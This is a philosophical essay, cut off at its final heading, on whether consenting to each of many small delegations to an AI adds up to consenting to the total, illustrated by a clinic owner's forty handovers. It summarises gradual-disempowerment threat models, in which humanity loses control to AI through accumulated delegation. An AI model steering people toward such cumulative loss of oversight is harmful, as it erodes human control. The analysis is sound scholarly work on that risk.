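# Whether consent to each minor handover to AI amounts to consent to the accumulated total

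## The argument that many small consents add up to one large one

People, companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems one kind at a time. A firm lets software answer its routine mail, later lets it pay small invoices, and later still lets it draw up the budget. Each step is a handover, in which a principal (the person, organisation or public on whose behalf the AI acts) lets an AI system make or carry out one kind of decision that a person made before. Each handover may be small, useful and freely agreed to, but the total, meaning all the decision-making power the AI holds from every handover so far, can still be large. The question is whether a principal who consented to every handover has thereby consented to the total.

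### A clinic and its forty handovers

For example, the owner of a small medical clinic might bring in an AI assistant run by an outside company and make 40 handovers to it over two years. The first gives the assistant the diary. The 8th adds routine email, the 15th ordering supplies, the 22nd paying bills under 500 dollars, and the 29th screening job applicants. With the 35th, the assistant starts choosing which matters reach the owner, and with the 40th, it takes over drafting and carrying out the budget. The other 33 are of the same everyday kind.

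Before each handover she reads a short description of the new task. She could refuse, but she agrees because the change saves her time. The assistant then does the task without lying to her or breaking down. Nobody ever shows her all forty handovers together, and she never adds them up herself. At the end of the two years she still owns the clinic and can legally end the contract, but in practice the assistant decides most of what happens there, including what she hears about. She says that she never agreed to this. The company replies that she agreed to all of it through forty separate approvals, which it has on file.

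Programmers already behave a little like the owner. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes research by the AI company Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users grant it more freedom as they gain experience. This suggests that willingness to delegate grows with use, though the evidence covers only one trade and concerns sessions rather than kinds of decision.

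### The same pattern in a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes something like the clinic's story for a civilisation. It argues that humanity could lose its influence over society through many small replacements of people by AI, without a sudden takeover or a coordinated grab for power by the machines. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. Once machines do the work better, that dependence ends, and voting and consumer choice weaken as well. Competition drives the process, since those who resist replacing people lose their place to those who go ahead. Losses in one domain also spread to others. For example, companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their new wealth on shaping policy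 and public opinion. The paper argues that this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which it counts as an existential catastrophe.

People could hand over power to AI systems without being forced or fooled at any step. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes people who "voluntarily grant them more and more power", even where each AI does what its user wants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls one such route accumulated delegation, in which each decision could be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge and revise decisions. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their practical influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so dependence and temporary delegation do not qualify. If small consents add up to one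 large one, a humanity that reached that point through accumulated delegation would have consented to it. That conclusion is startling enough to warrant checking the argument. One weakness is that if a clinic that turns the assistant down loses its patients to clinics that accept it, the owner's consent is less free than it looks.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that small handovers would accumulate so smoothly, arguing that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who notice, organise and push back. If Jedlička is right, the total would probably become a public dispute long before it was complete, and people would have a chance to accept or refuse it as a whole. But Jedlička grants that the historical parallels behind this criticism are mainly heuristic, so they give no assurance that the dispute would come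 in time.

Some evidence also bears on whether people later endorse what they approved in the moment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user feedback, people gave a thumbs-up to moderate and severe cases more often than to conversations in general. Some users who sent messages the AI had written also came to regret it. Because the researchers looked at single transcripts, they could argue that such episodes compound over time but could not measure whether they do.

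"Handover" has a second current use that is easy to confuse with the clinic's. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports on people in San Francisco who use the word to mean humanity surrendering its whole future to a superintelligent AI, and finds it hard to see where most people's consent would come in. The clinic presents nearly the reverse puzzle, because people consent to each handover.

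### The argument in four steps

The company's reply to the owner, set out in full, runs as follows.

1. The owner consented to each of the forty handovers.
2. The total is nothing over and above the forty handovers.
3. Consent to each of several things is consent to all of them together.
4. So the owner consented to the total.

Let *h*₁ to *h*₄₀ be the handovers, *T* the total, and C(*x*) the statement "the owner consented to *x*". Step 1 gives forty separate statements, C(*h*₁), C(*h*₂), …, C(*h*₄₀). Step 3 combines them into one, C(*h*₁ and *h*₂ and … and *h*₄₀). Step 2 then lets us replace that list with *T*, giving C(*T*). The argument is appealing because the company can trace every power the assistant holds to a specific act of consent on a specific date.

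Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to fault a step or show that "consented" changes its meaning along the way. Step 1 looks safe, but the owner consented to the budget (40) after the assistant had begun choosing which matters reached her (35), and earlier handovers may invalidate later consents, a process known as drift. Step 1 is also harder to state for a group, because a majority may approve every handover even though no majority would approve the total.

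One objection to step 2 is that the total may include something that no single handover does, such as control of the clinic. Two related puzzles are that many of the forty handovers may have had no noticeable effect, and that if the assistant did end up in control, it seems that some particular handover must have given it control. Step 3 depends on whether permission for each handover is permission for all of them, an inference that logicians call agglomeration. Even if the argument fails, its conclusion might hold because the owner may have consented to the total in general terms beforehand, tacitly, or after the fact. If she did not consent in any of these ways, the remaining question is when somebody owed her a fresh, explicit request.

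Engineers who design permissions for AI agents check the total as well as each permission, so they do not rely on anything like step 3. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that organisations write their permission rules as code that they can audit and verify before use, so that the combined effect of many separate grants stays within the system's safety limits. This is advice about security, though, and a set of grants can be unsafe even if the person who made them consented to all of them.

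### What permissive consent does

The consent in question is what philosophers call permissive consent, an act by which someone makes permissible what would otherwise wrong them. It releases other people from duties, as Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, puts it. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, gives a more exact account: when X validly consents to Y's doing something, X cancels a duty not to do it that Y owed to X. A hairdresser normally owes a stranger a duty to leave her hair alone. If she says yes to a haircut, that duty lapses, and the hairdresser does not wrong her by cutting. The clinic fits this pattern. The company would wrong the owner if its assistant paid her bills uninvited, and her yes at handover 22 removes that wrong. (Perhaps an AI system cannot owe anybody anything. The duty then lies with the company that runs it, and the reasoning is the same.)

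Even a sound argument from the forty consents would settle only whether the total wrongs the clinic's owner. Healey imagines someone burning a great painting with its owner's permission. This does not wrong the painting's owner, but it may still be wrong. One person also cannot ordinarily cancel a duty owed to someone else. When the clinic's owner lets the assistant screen job applicants (29), she gives up her own complaint but not the applicants'. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the same difficulty about bystanders affected by the actions of an agent they never dealt with.

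Healey also distinguishes permissive consent from consent to an authority such as a state, which can then impose duties on the person who consented. The owner let the assistant do things, but she never promised to do as it decides.

Valid consent must be informed, voluntary and given by someone competent to decide. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, adds that the content must be acceptable, since most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. Handing over a clinic's budget raises no such worry, though permanently disempowering a society might. The clinic's owner seems competent and seems to be acting voluntarily, at least if competitors are not pressing her too hard.

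The information condition is the difficult one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists three legal standards for how much a doctor must disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what this patient would find pertinent given her own values. Suppose the company must meet one of them at handover 22. Custom in the software trade probably requires only a description of bill-paying. But an owner who cares about running her own clinic might well consider the previous twenty-one handovers, and what they add up to, pertinent. Under the third standard, then, an accurate description of each task could still leave her underinformed. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* instead requires both parties to share an understanding of how the consent has changed what they owe each other. The owner and the company plainly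 shared one about bills, but it is much less clear that they shared one about who runs the clinic.

### What a consent covers

In *The Scope of Consent*, the philosopher Neil Manson separates the content of an act of consent from its scope. The content is who the consenter says may do what. The scope is the set of actions that the consent makes permissible. If a man signs away his motorbike under threat of death, the content of his act is clear but its scope is empty, because it makes nothing permissible.

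The scope of a person's consent covers types of action rather than particular events. If a woman lends her camera, it makes no difference which tie the borrower wears when he collects it, and she need not know what he will photograph. Manson concludes that everyone who consents does so without knowing countless facts about what the other person will do. Consent is open but has limits, like an order for five red apples, which many different sets of apples would satisfy but green apples would not. Manson applies this to the broad consent donors give to biobanks.

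This weakens the owner's simplest complaint, that she didn't know. Roughly, handover 22 lets the assistant pay any bill under 500 dollars. It covers hundreds of payments she never heard of, none of which wrongs her, but it doesn't cover a bill for 600 dollars. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) describes this sort of arrangement as authorising a procedure rather than each decision, and warns against presuming that consent in one domain carries over to another. Within the domain, though, her consent stands even if she didn't know about a payment, or would have refused had she known how things would turn out. In one of Manson's cases, a woman consents to casual sex with a man who takes it for the start of a relationship and pesters her for weeks. She wishes she had said no, but her consent was still valid.

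Manson holds that the scope of consent depends on what the consenter intends, against a background of norms. Suppose a patient lets a clinician take blood, and the clinician uses a syringe made in Scotland. The patient didn't know this, so she can't have intended to permit it, but the clinician does not wrong her, because no norm forbids using Scottish equipment on people. There is a norm against puncturing people's skin, so she did have to know about the puncture and intend to permit it. The dispute at the clinic is about whether the total is more like the syringe's origin or the puncture. If "leaves the assistant with most of the clinic's decisions" is just one more fact about handover 40, like the syringe's origin, then the owner's ignorance of it does not affect her consent. But if taking control of someone's business is itself an act that needs the owner's permission, she had to have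 it in mind, and no description she read mentioned it.

Manson adds that a patient with a horror of Scottish things can make the syringe's origin matter by saying so. This helps the company, because the owner could have said at the start that the assistant must never make more than half of her decisions, and she did not. Philosophers disagree about whether an unspoken limit counts. Holding her silence against her may be a bit harsh in any case, since few people state a limit on something they have not yet thought of.

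Dougherty, in a book also titled *The Scope of Consent*, ties scope to evidence instead. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022) reports his view that an action falls within the scope only if the other party's evidence sufficiently supports the reading that the consenter meant to cover it, and would still do so after diligent inquiry. Forty approvals of forty chores look like poor evidence that the owner meant to give up running her clinic. Ichikawa thinks the view confuses whether someone consented with whether the other party took enough care to find out. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient with faltering English has agreed to a biopsy would be careless not to check, but whether the patient consented does not depend on the doctor's evidence. If that is right, the owner may have consented to the total, and the company may still have treated her badly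 by never asking.

### Three meanings of "she consented to the total"

The argument's conclusion can therefore mean at least three things. It can mean that the total falls within what the owner has permitted, so the company does not wrong her when the assistant uses all forty powers at once. It can mean that she agreed to the total itself, with something like "the assistant will run most of my clinic" in mind. Or it can mean that she is responsible for the outcome and has no grounds to complain about it.

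If the conclusion means that the owner agreed to the total, it is false, because in the story of the clinic she never had the total in mind. Manson holds that nobody can unknowingly agree to something, although people can unknowingly permit it, as the patient permits the Scottish syringe. Step 2 cannot solve this problem. Someone who agrees to have lunch with her new neighbour has not agreed to have lunch with the mayor, even if the neighbour is the mayor. Likewise, even if the total is the same thing as the forty handovers, the owner could have agreed to it under one description and not under the other.

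Permission alone does not settle who can complain or who is responsible. Healey describes a patient who allows a surgeon to perform either of two procedures. The surgeon believes that one is much more likely to be better for her but performs the other. The surgeon still wrongs her, because her consent to the operation did not cancel the duty of care. If the company owed the owner a similar duty and watched the total grow, she could complain of its silence even though she had permitted every power on the list. People can also be responsible for things they did not permit. A driver who leaves the keys in the car has not permitted its theft, but an insurer may still hold the driver partly responsible, and an owner who never counted her handovers is in a similar position. The clinic's patients can hold her answerable for it whatever she did or did not permit.

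People tend to use the argument to support different claims. Someone who says that a society *chose* to hand itself over to AI is claiming that the society agreed to this, and forty consents, or forty million, do not show that it did. The company needs only permission. If forty separate permissions combine into one, the company has that permission even if the owner never thought about the total.

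## Whether permission for each handover is permission for all of them

Step 3 of the company's argument is that consent to each of several things is consent to all of them together. Many everyday statuses do not combine this way. A couple may be able to afford either of two houses but not both. The step can look too obvious to need a defence because other facts do combine, as someone who ate the soup and ate the bread ate both. Whether the owner's forty consents combine depends on which pattern consent follows, and logicians have worked out the answer for two closely related concepts, duty and permission.

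### Duties combine, but permissions do not

Deontic logic is the logic of duty and permission. Its standard system uses possible worlds, each of which is one complete way things could go. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains, there is always at least one acceptable world, roughly one in which everyone does what they are required to do. An act is required if it happens in every acceptable world, permitted if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none.

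In this system duties agglomerate. If A is required, it happens in every acceptable world, and if B is required, so does B. Both therefore happen in every acceptable world, so A and B together are required. With O for "it is required that", the rule is:

If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B).

The matching rule for permission fails. Suppose only two worlds are acceptable, one in which A happens without B and one in which B happens without A. A is permitted because of the first world and B because of the second, but doing both is forbidden because no acceptable world contains both. Similarly, a parent who offers a child cake or ice cream permits either one but not both.

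The same failure can occur with more than two acts. Suppose there are forty handovers and exactly forty acceptable worlds, each of which leaves out a different handover and contains the rest. Every handover is then permitted, and so is any set of thirty-nine, but all forty together are forbidden. So step 3 isn't a law of logic. If consents do combine, it must be because of something about consent in particular.

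### Williams on combining duties

Philosophers dispute even the rule for duties. Bernard Williams attacked it in his 1965 essay on moral conflict, *Ethical consistency*. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, illustrates the problem with Mary, who has carelessly promised to meet one friend at the airport at 7pm and another at a distant gym at the same time. She ought to go to the airport, and she ought to go to the gym. If duties agglomerate, she ought to do both. But she can't do both, so the common principle that "ought" implies "can" makes it false that she ought to, which is a contradiction.

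One way out is to deny that Mary has both duties. Fives (2024) describes how Williams later criticized this answer and associated it with "the morality system", a modern picture of morality in which one of two conflicting demands always gives way. Defenders of that picture have to add agglomeration as a premise to rule out real conflicts. Williams kept both duties and "ought implies can", and gave up agglomeration. He wrote that someone in such a conflict thinks "that he ought to do each of them". According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, most philosophers who believe in moral dilemmas also give up agglomeration and keep "ought implies can".

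Beirlaen replies that Williams went too far in rejecting the rule that duties combine. In an example from John Horty, the law requires Smith to fight in the army or do alternative service, and Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. Smith obviously ought to do the alternative service, but in standard deontic logic that follows only if we first combine the two duties into one, to fight or serve and also not to fight. Beirlaen therefore suggests combining duties only when it is possible to fulfil both. Mary's duties to attend two meetings at 7pm would then stay separate, but they would combine if one of them were instead a duty to be at the airport at 10pm.

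This repair doesn't help the company, because it was never impossible for the assistant at the clinic to use all forty powers at once. The difficulty with permissions is that someone can be allowed to do each of two things, and be able to do both, without being allowed to do both.

### Two drugs

Suppose a doctor asks a patient whether he may give her a sedative, and later whether he may give her a strong painkiller. She agrees each time. Each drug is safe alone at the planned dose, but she doesn't know that together they can stop her breathing. He gives her both at once. She consented to each drug, but it would be absurd for him to say that she had consented to the combination.

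A person who is owed a duty holds a claim, which she waives by consenting. The patient starts with three claims against the doctor: that he not give her the sedative, that he not give her the painkiller, and that he not give her both together. She waives the first when she consents to the sedative and the second when she consents to the painkiller. Neither consent was about the combination, so she still holds the third claim.

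The patient's surviving claim against the combination is separate from her claims against each drug, because it rests on her claim that the doctor not endanger her life. Before she agrees to anything, the doctor must not give her the sedative, so he also must not give her the sedative and the painkiller together. If her claim against the combination rested only on her claims against each drug, it would end once she waived those. So if the owner still has a claim against the total after her forty consents, that claim also needs its own basis. The obvious candidate is a claim to run her own business.

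The doctor, though, may have had all the consent he needed and simply been negligent. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (Keiser, 2022) also allows that an act can be wrong despite consent. We can check by asking whether consent to the combination would have made a difference. Doctors do sometimes give a sedative and a painkiller together while monitoring the patient's breathing. A patient who understands and accepts the risk can't complain that they did it without her consent, but our patient never agreed to the combination.

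The same thing happens when nobody is in physical danger. A woman with a rare disease might let researchers print her diagnosis in one article and the name of her village in another. If they print both in the same article, every neighbour will know who she is. She could have waived her claim not to be identified, but she didn't waive it by agreeing to two details that were harmless on their own.

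### How much each consent covers

The company could object that the two-world model uses too weak a notion of permission. In that model, an act is permitted if it happens in at least one acceptable world, and the owner's yes to bill-paying surely did more than that, since it covered hundreds of payments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger notion, on which an act is strongly permitted if doing it always leads to an acceptable result. But this notion would permit far too much. Paying the bills while holding thirty-nine other powers is one way of paying the bills, so if every way of paying them were acceptable, permission for handover 22 alone would be permission for the total.

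People who consent to an act do not consent to every way in which it might happen. Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, imagine someone who says at the front door that her visitors may come in. If they return in the middle of the night and enter without knocking, they do so without her consent, even though she agreed to their entering her home. Similarly, a patient who agrees to a sedative lets the doctor choose which arm to use, but not whether to add a drug that makes the sedative lethal.

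An ordinary consent therefore falls between the weak notion and the strong one, covering some ways of doing a thing but not others. If we treat the scope of each consent as a set of ways of using that power, then using all forty powers together has the owner's permission only if it falls within all forty sets. The inference fails if even one consent doesn't cover the combined use.

The condition is often easy to meet. If someone lets a neighbour water her plants and later lets him feed her cat, she has permitted both, because neither job changes what the other amounts to. At the clinic, keeping the diary and ordering supplies are probably like this. Choosing which matters reach the owner (35) and paying her bills (22) are different, because the assistant that pays the bills then also decides whether she hears about them.

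Consent also extends to the total when a single consent covers the whole series. A patient who agrees to thirty radiotherapy sessions after the doctor has explained the total dose has consented to that dose, but a patient who agrees to thirty separate scans at different hospitals over ten years has not consented to the total, even if the amount of radiation is the same. The owner's approvals look more like the scans, because each description covered one task and nobody presented it as part of a programme. *The Axiom of Consent* likewise defines authorisation one decision at a time, and does not treat existing control as evidence that anyone authorised it.

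### Acceptable beliefs and small risks

Belief behaves in a similar way. In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox (1961), a fair lottery has, say, a thousand tickets and exactly one winner. It seems reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, since its chance of losing is 99.9%. But anyone who combined the thousand beliefs would believe that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. In David Makinson's preface paradox (1965), a careful author believes each statement in her book but admits in the preface that some of them are bound to be wrong.

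Philosophers disagree about the lesson. Some deny that we should believe outright that a particular ticket will lose. But if a belief is acceptable whenever it is likely enough, then beliefs that are acceptable one by one may not be acceptable when combined, because each carries a small doubt and the doubts add up.

In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) describe the same pattern on a first date between near strangers. Any single hidden fact about one of them, such as how he voted or what he watches on television, is unlikely to be a deal breaker for the other, but it is quite likely that at least one hidden fact would be.

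The clinic's risks can pile up too. Suppose each handover carries a 1% chance of a serious loss, and the forty chances are independent. The chance that a given handover goes well is 0.99, so the chance that all of them do is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. The chance of at least one serious loss is therefore

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. An owner who shrugs at a risk of one in a hundred might well refuse a risk of one in three. If she had set herself a ceiling of 5%, she would have broken it at the sixth handover. To hold the risk from all forty to 1%, each would have to carry a risk of only about one in 4,000.

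These figures depend heavily on the losses being independent. The chance of at least one loss would be 40% if no two could happen together, but only 1% if a single fault would cause them all. One assistant does all forty jobs, so a bad software update could spoil many of them at once, and the true figure may be well under 33%. But the combined loss would then be much bigger than any the owner had weighed.

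I doubt that arithmetic can settle whether the owner consented to the combined risk, because the odds alone don't determine what she permitted.

People do consent to gambles. Tilton and Ichikawa discuss a case from the philosopher Hallie Liberto in which a woman has sex knowing she has a small chance of becoming pregnant, and does. She would have refused had she known the outcome, but she still consented to the gamble, if not to the pregnancy. Similarly, if the assistant pays a fraudulent invoice, the owner accepted that risk at handover 22. A driver who accepts the tiny risk of each trip also has no obvious complaint about the risk of a lifetime's driving. So forty acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one without anybody exceeding the owner's permission.

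The combined risk matters more to what the company should have told the owner. Bromwich and Millum separate what the person receiving consent must disclose from what the person giving it must understand. The company could truthfully report a 1% risk forty times and still not tell the owner the combined risk, which she needed to know. But on their account, consent fails through deceptive disclosure that controls the decision, and the company told her nothing false.

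### The reply that the last consent is enough

The company's best defence starts from the fact that the handovers came in sequence, whereas the two-drug case treats the consents as simultaneous. When the owner approved the fortieth handover, the other thirty-nine were already in force, so she was choosing a clinic with forty handovers over one with thirty-nine. On this view, her last consent was consent to the result, and the company doesn't need to add anything up. Similarly, if the patient knew that she had taken the sedative an hour ago and knew what the painkiller would do on top of it, but asked for it anyway, she could hardly say afterwards that she had agreed only to a painkiller.

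Deontic logic partly supports this. Permission for each of two things doesn't imply permission for both together, unless one of them holds in every acceptable world. If the first thirty-nine handovers are in place in every acceptable world, and the fortieth happens in one of them, then that world contains all forty. So as long as the earlier handovers are fixed, permission for the last one implies permission for the whole set.

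The reply also works only if the owner knows the running total. She approved all thirty-nine items, but she did so over two years and may not remember each one. Even if she does, remembering them is different from knowing what they add up to. The original two-drug case still applies to a patient who has forgotten the morning's sedative or never learned how it interacts with the painkiller.

Dougherty and his critics disagree about how much such ignorance matters. Bromwich and Millum report that in 2013 Dougherty defended the view that people waive only the rights they intend to waive, and that they haven't consented to an event if it has an unknown feature that would have made them refuse. On this view, the owner's consent to the budget handover fails if she would have turned it down had she seen that it left the assistant running her clinic.

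The rule is hard to accept, even though it seems to help the owner. In one of Dougherty's own examples, Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty has to say that Courtney's consent was invalid and that Candace merely has an excuse. Bromwich and Millum object that the view erases the difference between acts done without consent and many acts that people consent to and later regret. The rule would also give the owner less than she wants, since cancelling the fortieth consent would leave the other thirty-nine handovers in place.

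Tilton and Ichikawa would ask what she agreed to, rather than whether her agreement was valid. They think that what she agreed to depends on conventions about what a yes signifies, not on an objection she kept to herself. By saying yes to a description of budgeting, she gave permission to do the budget. The assistant was openly keeping the diary and answering the email when she said yes, so her permission plausibly covers budgeting by an assistant with those powers.

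The company's difficulty is with the earliest approvals. When the owner approved the first handover, the assistant had no other powers. It is hard to read "yes, keep my diary" as permission to keep the diary while also holding thirty-nine other powers. Her later approvals may have renewed the early ones on new terms, but nothing she read suggested that they did.

Dougherty's later book replaces the 2013 view with the account that ties scope to evidence, and under the principle Ichikawa quotes from it, scope depends on the evidence at a particular time. In a sequence of handovers, the scope of an old consent could therefore shrink while the owner does nothing. In the first month the company had excellent evidence that she meant the assistant to keep her diary, but two years later it had much weaker evidence that she meant it to do so on top of thirty-nine other things.

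Ichikawa finds this kind of change strange. If a doctor is unsure what a patient's faltering yes meant and then finds out by studying how she talks, Dougherty's principle implies that the doctor's research created consent. The shrinking diary consent is odd in the same way, though it matches a common reaction to the clinic, that an old approval gets less convincing as circumstances change.

The owner must also have been able to refuse the total. Refusing the fortieth handover would still have left her with thirty-nine. To refuse the total, she would have needed to be able to undo earlier handovers without too much difficulty, and some of them may have made this harder. This creates a problem for the reply. If the first thirty-nine can't be undone, permission for the last one implies permission for the whole set, but she can no longer refuse most of it. If they can be undone, she can refuse,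 but her permission for the budget doesn't show that she wants the rest to continue. An owner who read the full list, could cross out any item and crossed out none would have shown that, but the clinic's owner never saw a list.

Even knowledge and freedom may not be enough, because consenting to the last step can differ from consenting to the state it leads to. Imagine a host who agrees each evening, for forty evenings, to let a friend sleep on the sofa that night. The host knows how long the friend has stayed and could refuse on any evening. The friend does not wrong the host by staying, whether for one night or all forty. But if the friend then says that he lives there and wants a say in choosing the furniture, the host can fairly reply that they never discussed his living there or having a say.

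Keiser argues that either a person's state of mind or her outward behaviour can count as consent, depending on the context. The host's behaviour signalled permission for one more night, and in the host's mind the friend was still a guest, so neither supports the friend's claim to live there. An owner who kept count of her handovers would be in much the same position. She would have permitted the assistant to use all forty powers, but the company could not point to anything she did or thought that put the assistant in charge of the clinic, unless being in charge just means having those powers.

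## What the total has that no single handover has

Step 2 of the company's argument is that the total is nothing over and above the forty handovers. This is true in the sense that there is no forty-first handover, and an owner who undid all forty would undo the total. But the company also needs the total to have no feature that bears on the owner's permission and that every handover lacks on its own. This doesn't follow, because a whole can have features that none of its parts has, as when forty passengers fill a bus that none of them would fill alone.

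### When a feature of the parts carries over to the whole

The fallacy of composition is inferring that a whole has a feature merely from the fact that each of its parts has it. According to *The Fallacy of Composition* (2015), theorists have studied it little and textbooks give only trivial examples, though some people think it is everywhere and very important.

Inferring that the whole has a feature because every part has it is sometimes sound. If every part of a chair is wooden, the chair is wooden. But if every part is cheap, the chair may still be expensive. *The fallacies of composition and division revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2009) gives the example of a Rietveld designer chair made from cheap material. Arguing that a chair is cheap because its parts are cheap has the same form as the argument about wood, and both rely on the unstated premise that whatever is true of the parts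 is true of the whole. Whether the inference works depends on the feature.

*The fallacies of composition and division*, an article by van Eemeren and Grootendorst, introduced a test for whether a feature carries over between parts and whole. The feature must be absolute, which means we can tell whether something has it without comparing it with anything else or with a standard. It must also not depend on how the parts fit together.

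| | Does not depend on arrangement | Depends on arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute** | green, wooden (carries over) | poisonous, triangular (does not) |
| **Relative** | small, light (does not) | good, strong (does not) |

A heap of green peas is green, but a heap of small peas may not be small, because we judge the size of heaps and peas by different standards. Sodium and chlorine are both poisonous, but together they form table salt. A team of world-class footballers may not be a world-class team, because teams have to meet a different standard and the players have to work well together.

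The test is a little too strict, because being large carries over from the parts to the whole even though it involves comparison with a standard. If every part of a machine weighs more than a kilo, the machine does too. But the company is arguing from small parts, and being small often doesn't carry over.

### "Minor", "reversible" and "consented to"

Whether a handover is minor depends on what it is compared with. Paying bills under 500 dollars is minor compared with everything the clinic decides in a year, and the same may be true of every other handover. But if each one moved 2% of the clinic's decisions to the assistant, all forty together moved 80%.

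Van Eemeren and Garssen allow that context can justify an inference like this. A racing bike may be light because its parts are light compared with those of a normal racing bike. The company could similarly argue that each of the owner's handovers was modest compared with the matching handover at other clinics. That would show that she gave up less than other owners did, but not that she gave up little, since the others may have given up nearly everything.

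Whether a handover is reversible depends on what else the owner has handed over. A hospital with two generators can shut down either one for repairs, but not both at once. In the first few months the owner could easily have taken back the diary, because her receptionist was still there to keep it. Taking back forty jobs in the same week would require people she no longer employs.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes giving agents standing permission by default for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse. Most of the forty handovers would probably qualify if judged one at a time. The paper would also have software withdraw an agent's permissions if the agent stopped meeting the required standards of trust. The clinic's assistant does every job well, so it would never trigger that safeguard. Somebody would have to look at all forty permissions together to notice how much they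 add up to.

"Consented to" is harder to classify. It seems absolute, since we can tell that the owner permitted handover 22 without comparing it with anything. But the patient who agreed to a sedative and to a painkiller had not agreed to the two together, so consent can depend on how its objects combine. In van Eemeren and Garssen's examples, a salad of natural vegetables is natural, but a shampoo made with natural oils might not be, because manufacturing it may involve chemical processes that change the ingredients. In the clinic, keeping the diary and ordering supplies combine like the vegetables in the salad, while reading the email and paying the bills are more like the ingredients of the shampoo.

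This means the company can't show that the owner consented to the total by citing her forty approvals alone. It also has to explain why the way the powers fit together makes no difference to what she permitted. She may still have consented to the total, since a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion, and the test leaves us to judge case by case whether the arrangement matters.

### Organic wholes and the additive fallacy

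The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar point about value. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that we can't assume the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. His example is being conscious of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it, and consciousness alone doesn't add much, since people are also conscious of dull things. Yet Moore thought that consciousness of something beautiful is very valuable. He called a whole organic if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts.

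Moore also suggested, more tentatively, that a whole made entirely of indifferent things could be very good or very bad. The clinic may be such a whole. He insisted that a part has exactly the same value inside the whole as outside it. So the company could be right that handover 22 was harmless when the owner approved it and is harmless now, even if the total is bad for her. People can consent to things that are bad for them. But the owner judged forty times whether a handover was worth having, and if the clinic is an organic whole, those judgments don't add up to a judgment about the total.

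Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised a related habit in moral argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, his main example comes from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

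Kagan replied that this conclusion assumes each factor makes a fixed contribution to an act's moral status, and that we add these contributions together. But why add them rather than, say, multiply them? He also pointed out that someone could describe another pair of cases that differ only in that one is a killing and the other a letting die, and in which the killing seems far worse. If Rachels's method were sound, the two pairs would prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it is not.

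The company reasons in much the same way if it compares the clinic with and without each new power, finds almost no difference each time, and concludes that all the powers together make almost no difference. Powers that interact can break this reasoning even in simple arithmetic. Suppose the clinic receives 100 fake invoices a year. The receptionist reads the email and lets one fake in ten through, and the owner, who pays the bills, misses one in ten of those. So one fake invoice gets paid:

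100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant is exactly as careful as each of them. If it takes over only the email, the owner still stops nine-tenths of the fakes it lets through, and one gets paid. One also gets paid if it takes over only the bills. But if it does both jobs, no human check remains, and ten get paid if it misses the same fakes both times. Neither handover alone changes the number paid, so adding up their separate effects predicts no change. Together, they lead the clinic to pay nine more fake invoices a year.

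Anyone who compared the clinic just before and just after handover 22 would have found this jump, because the assistant was already reading the email. The step-by-step method could therefore have worked here. It failed because the owner read a description of paying bills, which can be accurate without mentioning who reads the email.

Some philosophers defend addition. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that many supposed counterexamples count something twice. If the value of "A and B" were always the value of A plus the value of B, then "A and A", which is just A, would be worth twice as much as A, and that is possible only if A is worth nothing. Brown's corrected rule is

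value(A and B) = value(A) + value(not-A or B),

where the last term stands for the most that B can add without overlapping A. This rule leaves room for interactions. If A is the email handover and B is the bill-paying handover, the loss of the human check can go into the last term.

But this kind of addition doesn't help the company, because the last term was never in the descriptions the owner read. Forty handovers form 780 pairs, and she read no description of any pair. Brown also thinks additivity is a significant claim only where the parts could exist independently, as a pedal can exist without a bicycle. Handovers can too, since an assistant that only paid bills would be an ordinary product.

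Schwarz's *Is value additive?* defends the view that we can always find how good a thing is overall by adding up the value of its features. The owner's complaint is also compatible with this view, because one of the total's bad features can be that no person checks the invoices.

### What appears only in the clinic's total

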